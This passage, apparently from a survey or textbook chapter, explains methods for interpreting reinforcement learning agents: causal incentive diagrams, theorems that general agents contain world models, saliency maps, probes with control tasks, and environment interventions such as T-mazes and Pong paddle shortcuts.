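The diagram also has to describe the agent's training conditions. Suppose that in training the walls were red whenever the door was closed. The wall colour would then carry the same information as the lamp, and an agent could do equally well by relying on either. Every optimal policy would still respond to the door, but neither the lamp nor the wall colour would have a response incentive, because an optimal policy could ignore either one and use the other. Theory therefore shows that information about the door reaches the decision, but not through which cue. To find out, a researcher has to test the agent in situations where the lamp and the wall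 colour indicate different door states.

An agent can also have an incentive to respond to a variable that has no value of information. Everitt and colleagues show this with a model that predicts students' university grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade. Once the model knows the school, knowing the student's race would not improve its prediction. Yet the model has an incentive to respond to race, because changing a student's race could change the school and hence the prediction. Withholding the school removes this incentive, but race would then be useful to the model if it became available.

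These tests require an analyst to know which arrows the diagram contains, and they can't rank incentives by strength. They also cover only a single decision. An analyst can treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, but the diagram then no longer shows what the agent responds to at each step.

### Agents that cope with changes to the environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) work in the opposite direction, recovering the diagram from the agent's behaviour. Their agent makes one decision in an environment where some variables may be hidden from it. They then change the environment and tell the agent what the change is. The change may set a variable to a fixed value, transform it by a rule that ignores all other variables (such as swapping "on" and "off"), or be a random mixture of such changes. The agent's regret is the amount by which its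 expected utility falls short of the best possible in the changed environment.

The theorem assumes that the best policy depends on the environment's probabilities and that the decision does not affect any other variable that affects the utility. If the agent has zero regret under every such change, its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, including hidden ones. This holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as one where a variable changes how much the utility varies but never its average.

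If the regret is at most δ, the policies determine an approximate causal model. Its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to find policies with low regret.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for correctly guessing whether a light is on, and a researcher wants to know p, the probability that the light is on when somebody forces a certain switch up. The agent guesses "on" when told that the switch has been forced up, so p is at least 1/2. The researcher then tells the agent that somebody will force the switch up with probability q and will otherwise force the light off. "On" is now correct with probability qp, so an optimal agent changes its guess where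 qp = 1/2. If it changes at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

The researcher repeats this with the switch forced down. A different probability would mean the switch affects the light. The full proof starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and works back to their causes.

Records of the switch and the light would not be enough for the agent to answer correctly. The two could be correlated because the switch controls the light or because the light controls the switch, and the correct guess when somebody forces the switch up depends on which is true.

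Most reinforcement learning tasks violate the assumption that the decision affects nothing else that matters. In the key-door room, fetching the key changes whether the agent can get through the door. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, since the assumption mainly simplifies their proofs, but they don't prove that it does. Their theorem also requires that the agent perform well after changes to every variable in the environment, and that the researcher know the utility function.

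### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions do change the state of the environment. The goals vary, but the environment is the same for all of them. It has finitely many states, and the agent sees the full state and has at least two actions to choose from. The agent can reach every state from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. The agent receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy.

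A goal is either a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. A subgoal might be to reach a particular state eventually or in the next step. A goal's depth n is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal of depth up to n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

The theorem concerns P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For any such agent with n greater than 1, a researcher can calculate an estimate P̂ from the policy alone, with an error of at most

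|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.24 at a depth of 11, 0.07 at 101 and 0.02 at 1,001. Such estimates for every state, action and outcome make up a world model, meaning a model that predicts what each action will do.

To extract a transition probability from an agent, the researcher gives it either-or goals. Suppose that pushing a jammed door opens it with probability 0.7, and the agent can always try again. The goal is either to step left first and then have at most k openings in ten pushes, or to step right first and then have more than k. The agent's first step shows which option it is more likely to achieve. When k = 6, the probability of at most six openings is 0.35, so an optimal agent steps right. When k = 7, the probability of at most seven is 0.62, so it steps left. The researcher then estimates the door's opening probability as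 (7 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.65. With a hundred pushes, the switch comes at k = 70, which gives an estimate of 0.695. The researcher needs only the agent's first step each time, so the agent never has to push the door.

Richens and colleagues also prove that agents pursuing only immediate outcomes need no such model. An agent can always choose the action most likely to produce a result on the next step, even if no one could infer from its choices how likely that result is. For example, if every action has the same chance of success, any choice is optimal, whether that chance is high or low.

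They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random experience, and measured the average error of the extracted probabilities:

| Maximum depth of the goals | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
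| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents because they all failed completely at some goals, but the procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from them. However, the agents already contained an explicit model of the environment and used it to choose actions. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can extract a model known to be there, but it is not evidence that an agent without a built-in model learns one.

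Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions, so the theorem also covers agents that see only part of the environment's state and agents that choose actions at random. For random policies, δ must be below one half, because an agent given an either-or goal could toss a coin to choose its first step and achieve at least half the best possible success rate without knowing how often the door opens. Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals the agent must handle. Goals that combine only two sequences of successes and failures are enough, whereas an either-or goal about ten pushes covers 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences.

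An agent needs less causal knowledge to cope with new goals than to cope with a changed environment. Suppose a lamp and a lock always change together. The agent can plan for any goal without knowing which one controls the other. But if somebody might cut the wire to the lamp, the agent would need to know this.

### Whether the agent uses the model

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The theorem treats the policy as a rule from inputs to actions, so it applies however the agent implements that rule. It would hold even for a huge lookup table that lists a good first step for every goal, though no single entry represents the chance that the door opens. In a neural network, the information must be somewhere in the activations, since these determine the actions, but the theorem doesn't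 show where or in what form. Researchers have to edit the activations to find out whether the agent uses them to plan.

The results also imply little about a narrow agent. Agents A and B had one goal each, so nobody could give them the either-or goals, and agent B succeeded without taking the door into account. Even a general agent may contain little information about rare events, because when P is very small, an error within the bound can be many times larger than P.

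Researchers have long disagreed about whether capable agents need world models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from perceiving and acting without any internal representation. Richens and colleagues reply that any agent general enough to meet their conditions must have learned a model. This is a good answer for such agents, but it doesn't apply to agents with a few fixed goals, which include most of the game-playing agents that researchers have examined.

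Earlier theorems reached similar conclusions, but critics raised reasonable objections to them. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem often summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Both papers object that it shows only that the best regulator can be deterministic. By that standard, a policy that always takes the same action would count as a model. Other theorems show that agents with consistent preferences behave as if they had certain beliefs, but an analyst can fit beliefs even to an agent that acts at random. The newer results avoid both problems because they recover the environment's actual probabilities.

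Richens and colleagues also criticise the usual way of gathering evidence from inside networks, which is to edit a representation and check that the agent acts as if the world had changed. They argue that this risks circularity, because an agent that adapts sensibly to such edits must already have a causal model. The criticism would be fair if researchers assumed that the agent adapts, but they test whether it does, and the agent can fail, as the Sokoban agent did for most edits to its planned route.

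## What observation can show: behaviour records, saliency maps and probes

Researchers have to examine a particular agent to learn which cues it responds to and which of its activations matter, because theory doesn't answer these questions. The easiest approach is to collect data without changing the task or the network. Researchers can record ordinary episodes, map which parts of the screen affect the network's output, or train probes on its activations.

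### When watching cannot settle the question

Déletang and colleagues built an environment in which observation alone cannot show what causes what. A blue agent and a red agent stand in a corridor, and both step left or right at the same time. One leads, picking its direction at random, and the other imitates it but sometimes goes the wrong way. The analyst has to find out which agent leads.

Suppose the imitator goes the wrong way 10% of the time. If blue leads, both agents go left with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, both go right with probability 0.45, and each of the two possible mismatches has probability 0.05. These probabilities are the same if red leads, so an analyst who starts by assigning a probability of 0.5 to blue leading will still assign 0.5 after watching a million steps. The order of events often helps with such questions, but it can't help here because the agents move simultaneously.

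A single intervention breaks the tie. The analyst pushes red to the left and watches blue. If red leads, blue copies it and goes left with a probability of 0.9. If blue leads, the push doesn't affect blue, which goes left with a probability of 0.5. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that blue leads:

if blue goes left: (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.357  
if blue goes right: (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.833

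Déletang and colleagues report 0.361 and 0.823, which fit a mismatch rate of about 11%. (They describe the imitator as taking a random action 10% of the time. If that meant tossing a fair coin, it would go the wrong way only 5% of the time, and the probabilities would be 0.345 and 0.909.)

Blue going right is the stronger evidence, because an imitator rarely fails to copy, while an independent agent matches the push half the time by chance. One push doesn't prove either hypothesis, but if blue copied five pushes in a row, the probability that blue leads would fall to about 0.05.

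The same difficulty arises whenever two variables always change together in a record. If the walls of the key-door room were red exactly when the door was closed, a record of ordinary episodes could not show whether an agent responded to the wall colour or to the door.

### How a saliency map is made

A saliency map is a picture of the agent's input in which brighter regions have more influence on the network's output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) introduced a widely used version for agents that play Atari games from the screen. Their method blurs a small patch of the current frame and measures how much the output changes.

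Let I be the frame, A a blurred copy of the whole frame, and M a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen location and fades to 0 around it. The altered frame is

I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The network produces a score uₐ for each action a, which it then converts into the probability of taking that action. If u′ₐ is the score with the altered frame, the saliency of the location is

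S = ½ Σₐ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²

The researchers repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction. They made a second map in the same way for the network's estimate of future reward. They blurred each patch because covering it with a grey square would add edges and colours that the network might respond to.

The saliency S measures changes in the action scores, which need not change what the agent does. If blurring a patch raised the scores of all six actions by 1, the saliency would be 3, but the probabilities of the actions would stay the same.

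Second, the method blurs only the current frame. These agents had a memory layer, so information from earlier frames could still affect their decisions. A low score for the ball may mean that the agent ignores it, or that the agent already has the ball's path in memory. Redundant components look unimportant for the same reason when a researcher disables them one at a time.

### What researchers read from the maps

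Greydanus and colleagues trained agents on Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout. The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. But while the agent prepared the shot, the saliency map showed little saliency on the ball or anywhere else except the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the game was fully predictable. This is plausible, but the map alone can't rule out that the agent was tracking the ball through memory. Researchers later altered the game and found that Pong agents can rely on the opponent's paddle.

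In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball can bounce behind the wall. The researchers found that the tunnel's location suddenly became salient and stayed so until the tunnel was finished. They described this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode".

The researchers' best evidence for saliency maps came from agents they had given a shortcut. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained agents to predict that move. Control agents received random hints. Both kinds of agent matched or exceeded human scores, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games.

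The maps also helped people without expertise. Of 31 students who watched a hint-reading agent and a control agent play Breakout, 35.5% correctly said the control agent had the more robust strategy before they saw the maps, and 58.1% did afterwards.

This experiment shows that a saliency map can expose a shortcut when it occupies its own part of the screen, but not that a researcher can correctly infer from a bright region what the agent is using it for.

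### Testing the readings

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 11 that cited saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents' behaviour. These papers made 46 such claims. In all 46, the researchers treated salient regions as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

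"Exploratory Not Explanatory: Counterfactual Analysis of Saliency Maps for Deep Reinforcement Learning" proposes stating each claim about a saliency map in the form "X is salient on the screen, so the agent has learned representation R, which produces behaviour B". It tests three such claims using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters change the game state directly.

An experimenter can change the game's state, for example by moving the ball, and the game then draws an ordinary frame with the ball in its new position. Blurring the ball on the screen instead creates an image that the game would never produce, and the network may respond to it in ways that reveal little about normal play.

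The claim about Breakout was that the agent recognises a partly finished tunnel and aims the ball at it. If so, the tunnel should remain salient when the wall of bricks moves sideways. But its saliency fell when the bricks moved left and rose when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The saliency therefore depended on where the tunnel was, not just on whether there was one.

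In the game Amidar, the player must cover a set of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, or made it count down, and ran each version 50 times. Reward changed by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the two changes was between 0.041 and 0.274.

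Changing the displayed score affected how well the agent played, so the saliency map correctly marked the score as important. But the map looked much the same whether the change harmed performance a lot or a little. The experiment also doesn't establish that the agent used the score to find its way, because an unfamiliar number on the screen might have disrupted the agent for other reasons.

In Amidar, nearby enemies seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent identified them in order to avoid them. The researchers first checked this without intervening, by recording each enemy's distance and saliency over 1,000 frames. The correlations for the five enemies ranged from −0.298 to 0.119, and the researchers concluded that there was no relationship. That conclusion is a little too strong, because one enemy's correlation was −0.275 with a very small p-value, and a negative correlation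 is what the claim predicts. Another enemy's correlation was significant but positive. The intervention was more decisive, because when the researchers moved the enemies nearer or further away, all five correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant.

The Breakout and enemy tests measured changes in saliency, not in behaviour. They show that the maps were poor evidence for the claims, but the agent may still have aimed at tunnels in some positions or avoided enemies successfully. The three tests also used only one type of agent, which had no memory layer. Still, Atrey and colleagues make a convincing case that researchers can use saliency maps to form hypotheses but need other experiments to test them.

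### How researchers train a probe

Saliency maps indicate which parts of the screen the network is sensitive to, but not which concepts it has computed from those pixels. To test for a chosen concept, a researcher trains a probe to predict it from the network's activations, then scores the probe on inputs not used in training.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, did this on a large scale. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and chooses its moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers studied only the network, which has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each.

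Their concepts were functions that turn a chess position into a number. A simple one is 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise, while a more complex one scores how freely the player's pieces can move. Many came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program with a hand-written method for evaluating positions, and the researchers wrote another 116. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games.

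For a concept with value cₙ in position n and activations zₙ, the probe's weights w and constant b minimise

(1/N) Σₙ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

The first term is the average squared error. The second penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, which makes a probe with thousands of weights less likely to fit accidental patterns.

A probe's good score means little without a baseline. A chess position fully determines each of these concepts, so a powerful enough probe could calculate them from the board alone. The researchers therefore also trained probes on the raw input, and found that many concepts were easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations than from the board. The network can't add information about the position, but it can put that information into a form that a linear probe can read. The researchers also trained probes to predict random numbers, to check whether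 the probes could fit arbitrary targets.

They repeated the procedure for every layer at many points during training. Many concepts became readable at about the same time, early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run gave very similar results. They also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from the human concepts. Early in training, the value of the pieces was the main predictor, and king safety and piece mobility became important only later.

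These patterns are evidence of what the network computes and when, but McGrath and colleagues are clear that their probes measure correlation, not causation. A concept may predict AlphaZero's evaluation because the evaluation depends on it, or because both depend on something else about the position.

A probe also finds only concepts that researchers think to look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead searched AlphaZero's activations for chess concepts without using human labels, then asked four leading grandmasters to learn them from example positions.

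### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Comparing a probe with one trained on the raw input doesn't fully settle whether the network computed the variable or the probe learned to compute it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a more direct check and tested it on ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 categories, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its category.

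They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise random labels nearly as well, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammatical categories.

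Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks most important. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps the probe with both tasks.

Control tasks have a weakness, because high control accuracy may mean either that the probe is good at memorising or that the representation makes each word's identity easy to read. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% accuracy on the control task and looked the least selective of those compared, although other evidence in the same study suggested otherwise.

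A control task has to preserve any shortcut the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which of a language model's intermediate states would work when patched into another run. States from early in the model's reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting how early a state came. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes outperformed their controls.

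Time would be a similar problem in the key-door room. An agent is more likely to have the key late in an episode, so a probe for "has the key" might only be detecting how many steps have passed. Shuffling the labels among states from the same time step would control for this.

### Readable but unused, and used but unreadable

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the policy uses the concept. AlphaZero's network, like a transformer, passes a copy of each layer's activations on to the next, so information can persist through later layers whether or not those layers use it. Concepts also tend to occur together. A player with more pieces usually has more possible moves, so a probe for one concept may partly detect the other.

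A failed probe is equally inconclusive. Suppose a network has two activations, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the concept is whether they differ. A linear regression on the two activations explains none of the variation in the concept, because neither alone is related to it. Yet the network's next layer could compute the concept from them. A strong penalty on the probe's weights can also make the probe miss a concept spread thinly over thousands of activations.

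A more powerful probe is less likely to miss a variable that the agent's network encodes, but more likely to compute the variable itself. No setting avoids both problems, so researchers usually report several probes along with their controls.

### A probe that fails when the mechanism changes

Researchers normally test a probe on new examples of the same kind as those used to train it. This doesn't show whether the probe has found the concept or something that merely accompanied it in those examples. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, examined this problem with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model. They gave it records of experiments in small artificial worlds and asked yes-or-no questions about what an action affected or how long the effect took. They trained probes to predict the correct answer from the model's activations for 12 families of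 worlds, then tested the probes on six other families, including cases where the names or the delays had changed.

The scores below are balanced accuracies, for which guessing gives 0.5:

| Source of the answer | Original mechanisms | New names | Changed delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the question alone | 0.736 | 0.611 | 0.000 |
| Qwen's own preference for yes or no | 0.653 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
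| Linear decoder on the last layer | 0.958 | 0.847 | 0.583 |
| Nonlinear decoder on the last layer | 0.944 | 0.875 | 0.250 |

Both decoders score very well on the original mechanisms and still do well with new names. When the delays change, the linear decoder is barely better than guessing, and the nonlinear one scores far below 0.5, which suggests that it had learned a cue that now pointed to the wrong answer. A simple rule that compared the paired trials in each record identified every changed delay, so the records did contain the right answer.

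In the first column, the linear decoder is far more accurate than Qwen, so much of the information the decoder can extract apparently doesn't affect Qwen's answers.

The researchers kept Qwen frozen throughout and did not train it by reinforcement learning on these tasks. The result is therefore a reason for caution about probes, but it doesn't show how trained agents represent delays. Qwen may also have encoded the new delays in a way that these decoders couldn't read.

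Zhang and colleagues found a similar failure in TD-MPC2, a model that predicts how simulated robots will respond to actions. A decoder trained on its activations correctly predicted the direction of an action's effect 91.9% of the time. After they reversed one of the robot's actuators (the parts that move it), accuracy fell to 5.7% for actions involving that actuator. This failure is unsurprising because the model was frozen and could not learn about the reversal. But in both cases, the original score did not indicate what would happen when the mechanism changed.

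### Choosing candidates and ruling out claims

Observation is most useful for deciding what to test. A network like AlphaZero's has more than 300,000 activations, and probes can narrow the search to a few layers and directions. Researchers studying Sokoban agents use probes to find possible plans before editing them. Researchers studying a maze-solving network used statistics of its behaviour to find which maze features predicted where it would go.

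A saliency map can also point to a problem outside the network. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that their Ms. Pac-Man agents did not track the ghosts they were supposed to avoid. They therefore checked the rewards and found that an agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it.

Observation alone can refute some claims, because they predict a pattern in ordinary records. One such claim is that the state of the door affects agent B's reward by changing whether the agent decides to fetch the key. The room sets the door at random, so ordinary episodes allow a fair comparison between open and closed doors. Agent B takes the key almost every time in both cases, which rules out any sizeable effect of the door on that decision, and therefore any sizeable effect on reward through it.

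But the analyst has to check whether the door affects what the agent does. Agent A's reward barely depends on the door either, so an analyst who checked only the reward might reject the pathway for A as well. Yet the same record shows that A takes the key far more often when the door is closed.

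## Changing the environment and watching the agent

When two features of the world always change together, an experimenter can find out which one an agent responds to by changing only one of them. The experimenter stops training so that the policy stays fixed, sets the chosen feature at random in each episode, and compares the agent's choices across the feature's values. Because those values are random, any consistent difference must be an effect of that feature.

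### Moving the reward

Déletang and colleagues did this with a T-shaped maze. A pill at the end of the left or right arm gives the reward, and the floor is either grass or sand. They trained two agents, different from those in the key-door room. They trained agent A only on mazes with grass when the pill was on the left and sand when it was on the right. (Their description gives the opposite pairing, but the results fit only this one.) They trained agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill location.

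In the experiment, they began with a maze of the matched kind and decided at random whether to move the pill to the other arm. They also changed the floor at random. The estimates come from 1,000 episodes:

| Probability that the agent goes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Left, ordinary episodes with the pill on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Right, ordinary episodes with the pill on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
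| Left under do(pill = left) | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Right under do(pill = right) | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Left under do(floor = grass) | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Right under do(floor = sand) | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Both agents perform almost perfectly in ordinary episodes. But agent A goes left 53.6% of the time when the experimenter puts the pill on the left, and 52.7% of the time (1 − 0.473) when the experimenter puts it on the right. Moving the pill therefore changes how often agent A goes left by less than one percentage point, while changing the floor changes it by 98 points. For agent B, moving the pill has an effect of 99 points and changing the floor has an effect of about 1.

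The pill test alone would not have shown what agent A was doing, because an agent that picked an arm at random would get nearly the same result. The floor test was needed to show that A follows the floor. Déletang and colleagues point out that this second step can be much harder. The pill is an obvious thing to test because the task is about it, but an analyst has to guess what else the agent might be using.

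### Why the training data can't answer the question

The researchers calculated the effect of moving the pill with the adjustment formula, a standard tool of causal inference. In ordinary episodes, the chance that the agent goes left when the pill is on the left is

P(left | pill left) = Σ_f P(left | floor f, pill left) · P(floor f | pill left)

The adjustment formula changes only the last term:

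P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ_f P(left | floor f, pill left) · P(floor f)

The ordinary calculation weights each type of floor by how often it occurs with a left-hand pill. The adjusted calculation weights it by how often it occurs overall, because moving the pill doesn't change the floor. The adjustment is correct if the type of floor accounts for every link between the pill's location and the agent's choice other than the effect of the pill itself.

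In agent A's training mazes, the floor was always grass when the pill was on the left. The adjustment formula gives sand a weight of about one half, so it requires the probability that the agent goes left when the floor is sand and the pill is on the left. The analyst can't estimate that probability by collecting more training episodes, because none of them combine a sand floor with a pill on the left.

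Software may still produce an answer when some mazes are missing. The flat prior that Déletang and colleagues used gives each arm a probability of 0.5 when there are no data. If they had used only matched mazes, the formula would have given about 0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.748 for both agents. The second term would have come from the prior rather than the agents' behavior. An experimenter has to build the missing mazes and run the agents in them.

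### Pushing an agent to the other wall

An intervention can also test where an agent stores information. Déletang and colleagues used one to discover that an agent without a memory layer was using its position in a wide corridor to record a cue. The cue was a tile at the start of the corridor, grass if the reward was at the left end and sand if it was at the right. The agent could see only one tile around itself, so the cue soon disappeared from view.

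This agent was a convolutional network that could respond only to what it currently saw. The researchers compared it with an agent that had an LSTM, a recurrent layer that carries information from each step to the next. Near the end of the corridor, they pushed the agent to the opposite wall in a random half of the episodes.

| Probability that the agent | With LSTM memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
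| Walks on the left after grass | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Walks on the right after sand | 0.996 | 0.985 |
| Ends on the left after grass, no push | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Ends on the right after sand, no push | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Ends on the left after grass, pushed to the right | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Ends on the right after sand, pushed to the left | 0.996 | 0.004 |

Both agents normally walk on the side where the reward is, so position predicts the final turn equally well for both. After the push, the LSTM agent still reaches the correct end, while the convolutional agent usually continues to the end on its new side.

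For the convolutional agent, position therefore mediates the cue's effect on the turn, and setting the position removes that effect. The LSTM agent's position also depends on the cue, but the cue can also affect its turn through the network's memory. The push doesn't show which activations encode the cue.

The convolutional agent had to store the cue outside its network. The LSTM agent could have stored it inside or outside, because following the wall would have earned just as much reward in training. The presence of a memory layer therefore doesn't show that an agent uses it for a particular piece of information.

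### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The same kind of shortcut exists in Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found it in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), using agents whose decisions a person can read. These agents have a "concept bottleneck", which means they choose actions using only a list of the objects on the screen and the relations they calculate between those objects, such as distance. The researchers then converted the part of the network that chooses actions into a decision tree.

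In one Pong position, the tree's decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball vertically with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the ball's height and the height of the opponent's paddle was 0.996, so an agent could use that paddle to estimate the ball's height.

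The researchers then made the opponent's paddle invisible but kept it in play. Agents trained on the normal game fell to about the level of random play, whether they had a concept bottleneck or an ordinary deep network. Saliency maps had not indicated this problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

A concept bottleneck makes the shortcut easier to find and remove but does not prevent it. When the researchers took the opponent off the list of objects during training, the agents could play with the opponent visible or hidden. In the ordinary game, these agents scored 17.5 and agents that could use the opponent's position scored 17.2, on a scale from −21 to 21. The shortcut brought no measurable advantage, and no one could have detected it from the score. Rewarding agents for keeping their paddle level with the ball also stopped them from relying on the opponent, but the researchers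 had to know about the shortcut before they could apply either remedy.

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) changed the game less drastically. They left the opponent visible but made it stand still after returning the ball until the agent had hit it back. They had no access to the game's source code, so they edited its working memory while it ran. Two memory cells contain the opponent's position, and changing one of them has no effect because the game overwrites it at every step.

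They tested agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| PPO trained on ordinary Pong | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| PPO trained on the changed game | Not reported | 18.1 |
| Humans who practised on ordinary Pong | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random play | Not reported | −20.1 |

PPO agents trained on the changed game learned to win it, so the drop from 16.0 to −12.6 doesn't mean the game had become too hard. The human players lost both versions by similar margins, so the change did not make them worse.

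A causal world model might prevent the shortcut by representing that the ball's movement determines where the agent should place its paddle. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, extracted such a model of Pong by searching for equations that predict how values in the game's memory change. They did not train an agent with it, so there is no evidence yet that it would help. Their search also mistakenly used the ball's vertical speed to update the opponent's position, because the ball and the opponent nearly always had the same vertical speed in the recorded game. They propose adding interventions, such as changing the ball's speed and checking whether the rule for the opponent's position changes immediately.

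### Reliance or unfamiliarity

If an agent fails in a changed environment, it may have relied on the feature that the experimenter changed, or its network may respond badly to unfamiliar input. For example, hiding the opponent's paddle removes a cue but also produces screens that never occurred in training.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, try to deal with this by simplifying games and using people as a control. Each of 128 people practised one of 15 Atari games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a changed version for another 15. The researchers also tested several kinds of trained agent on about 30 variations of 17 games. Every kind of agent did worse overall on the changed games. Agents with concept bottlenecks had the smallest drop, at 20%. People adapted far better. The researchers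 conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts.

The human control shows that a changed game is no harder for people, but it doesn't show that the agents failed because of a shortcut. In *HackAtari*, for example, Delfosse and colleagues gave all the cars the same colour in Freeway, a game where the player guides a chicken across a road. PPO's score fell from 31.4 to 24.6, although the cars moved as before. The agent may have used the colours to tell the cars apart, or the new colours may just have disrupted its network.

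In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her joey, but agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys for points. Removing the monkeys and the falling coconuts reduced PPO's score from 1,838 to 0. Agents trained on this safer version also scored 0. The change removed a source of reward as well as a danger, so the drop is poor evidence that the agent misread the screen.

A failure is more convincing evidence of a suspected shortcut when the agent fails in the specific way that the shortcut predicts. Agent A had never seen a maze with a sand floor and a pill on the left, but it went right, as an agent that followed the floor would. Likewise, when the researchers pushed the convolutional agent to one side, it usually went to the end on that side. Unfamiliarity alone would not explain such consistent choices.

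The Pong scores are less specific, because an agent would lose points whether it followed the motionless opponent or moved erratically in response to the opponent's odd behaviour. The decision tree is direct evidence for the agents with a concept bottleneck, but the evidence for ordinary deep networks is mainly the drop in scores. A better test would be to display the opponent's paddle a fixed distance above its usual position and measure whether the agent's own paddle shifts by the same amount.

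Experimenters can also make an equally unfamiliar change to something that shouldn't matter. If the agent copes with that change but fails when the suspected cue moves, unfamiliarity is less likely to explain the failure. Success is easier to interpret than failure. For example, the LSTM agent reached the correct end after a push, so it can't have depended on staying near the original wall.

### Searching for variables to test

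In all these experiments, someone first suspected a particular variable. Déletang and colleagues say that finding the right hypotheses takes ingenuity and a lot of work, and that it is unclear how to automate this. Two other groups have tried to learn the variables from data.

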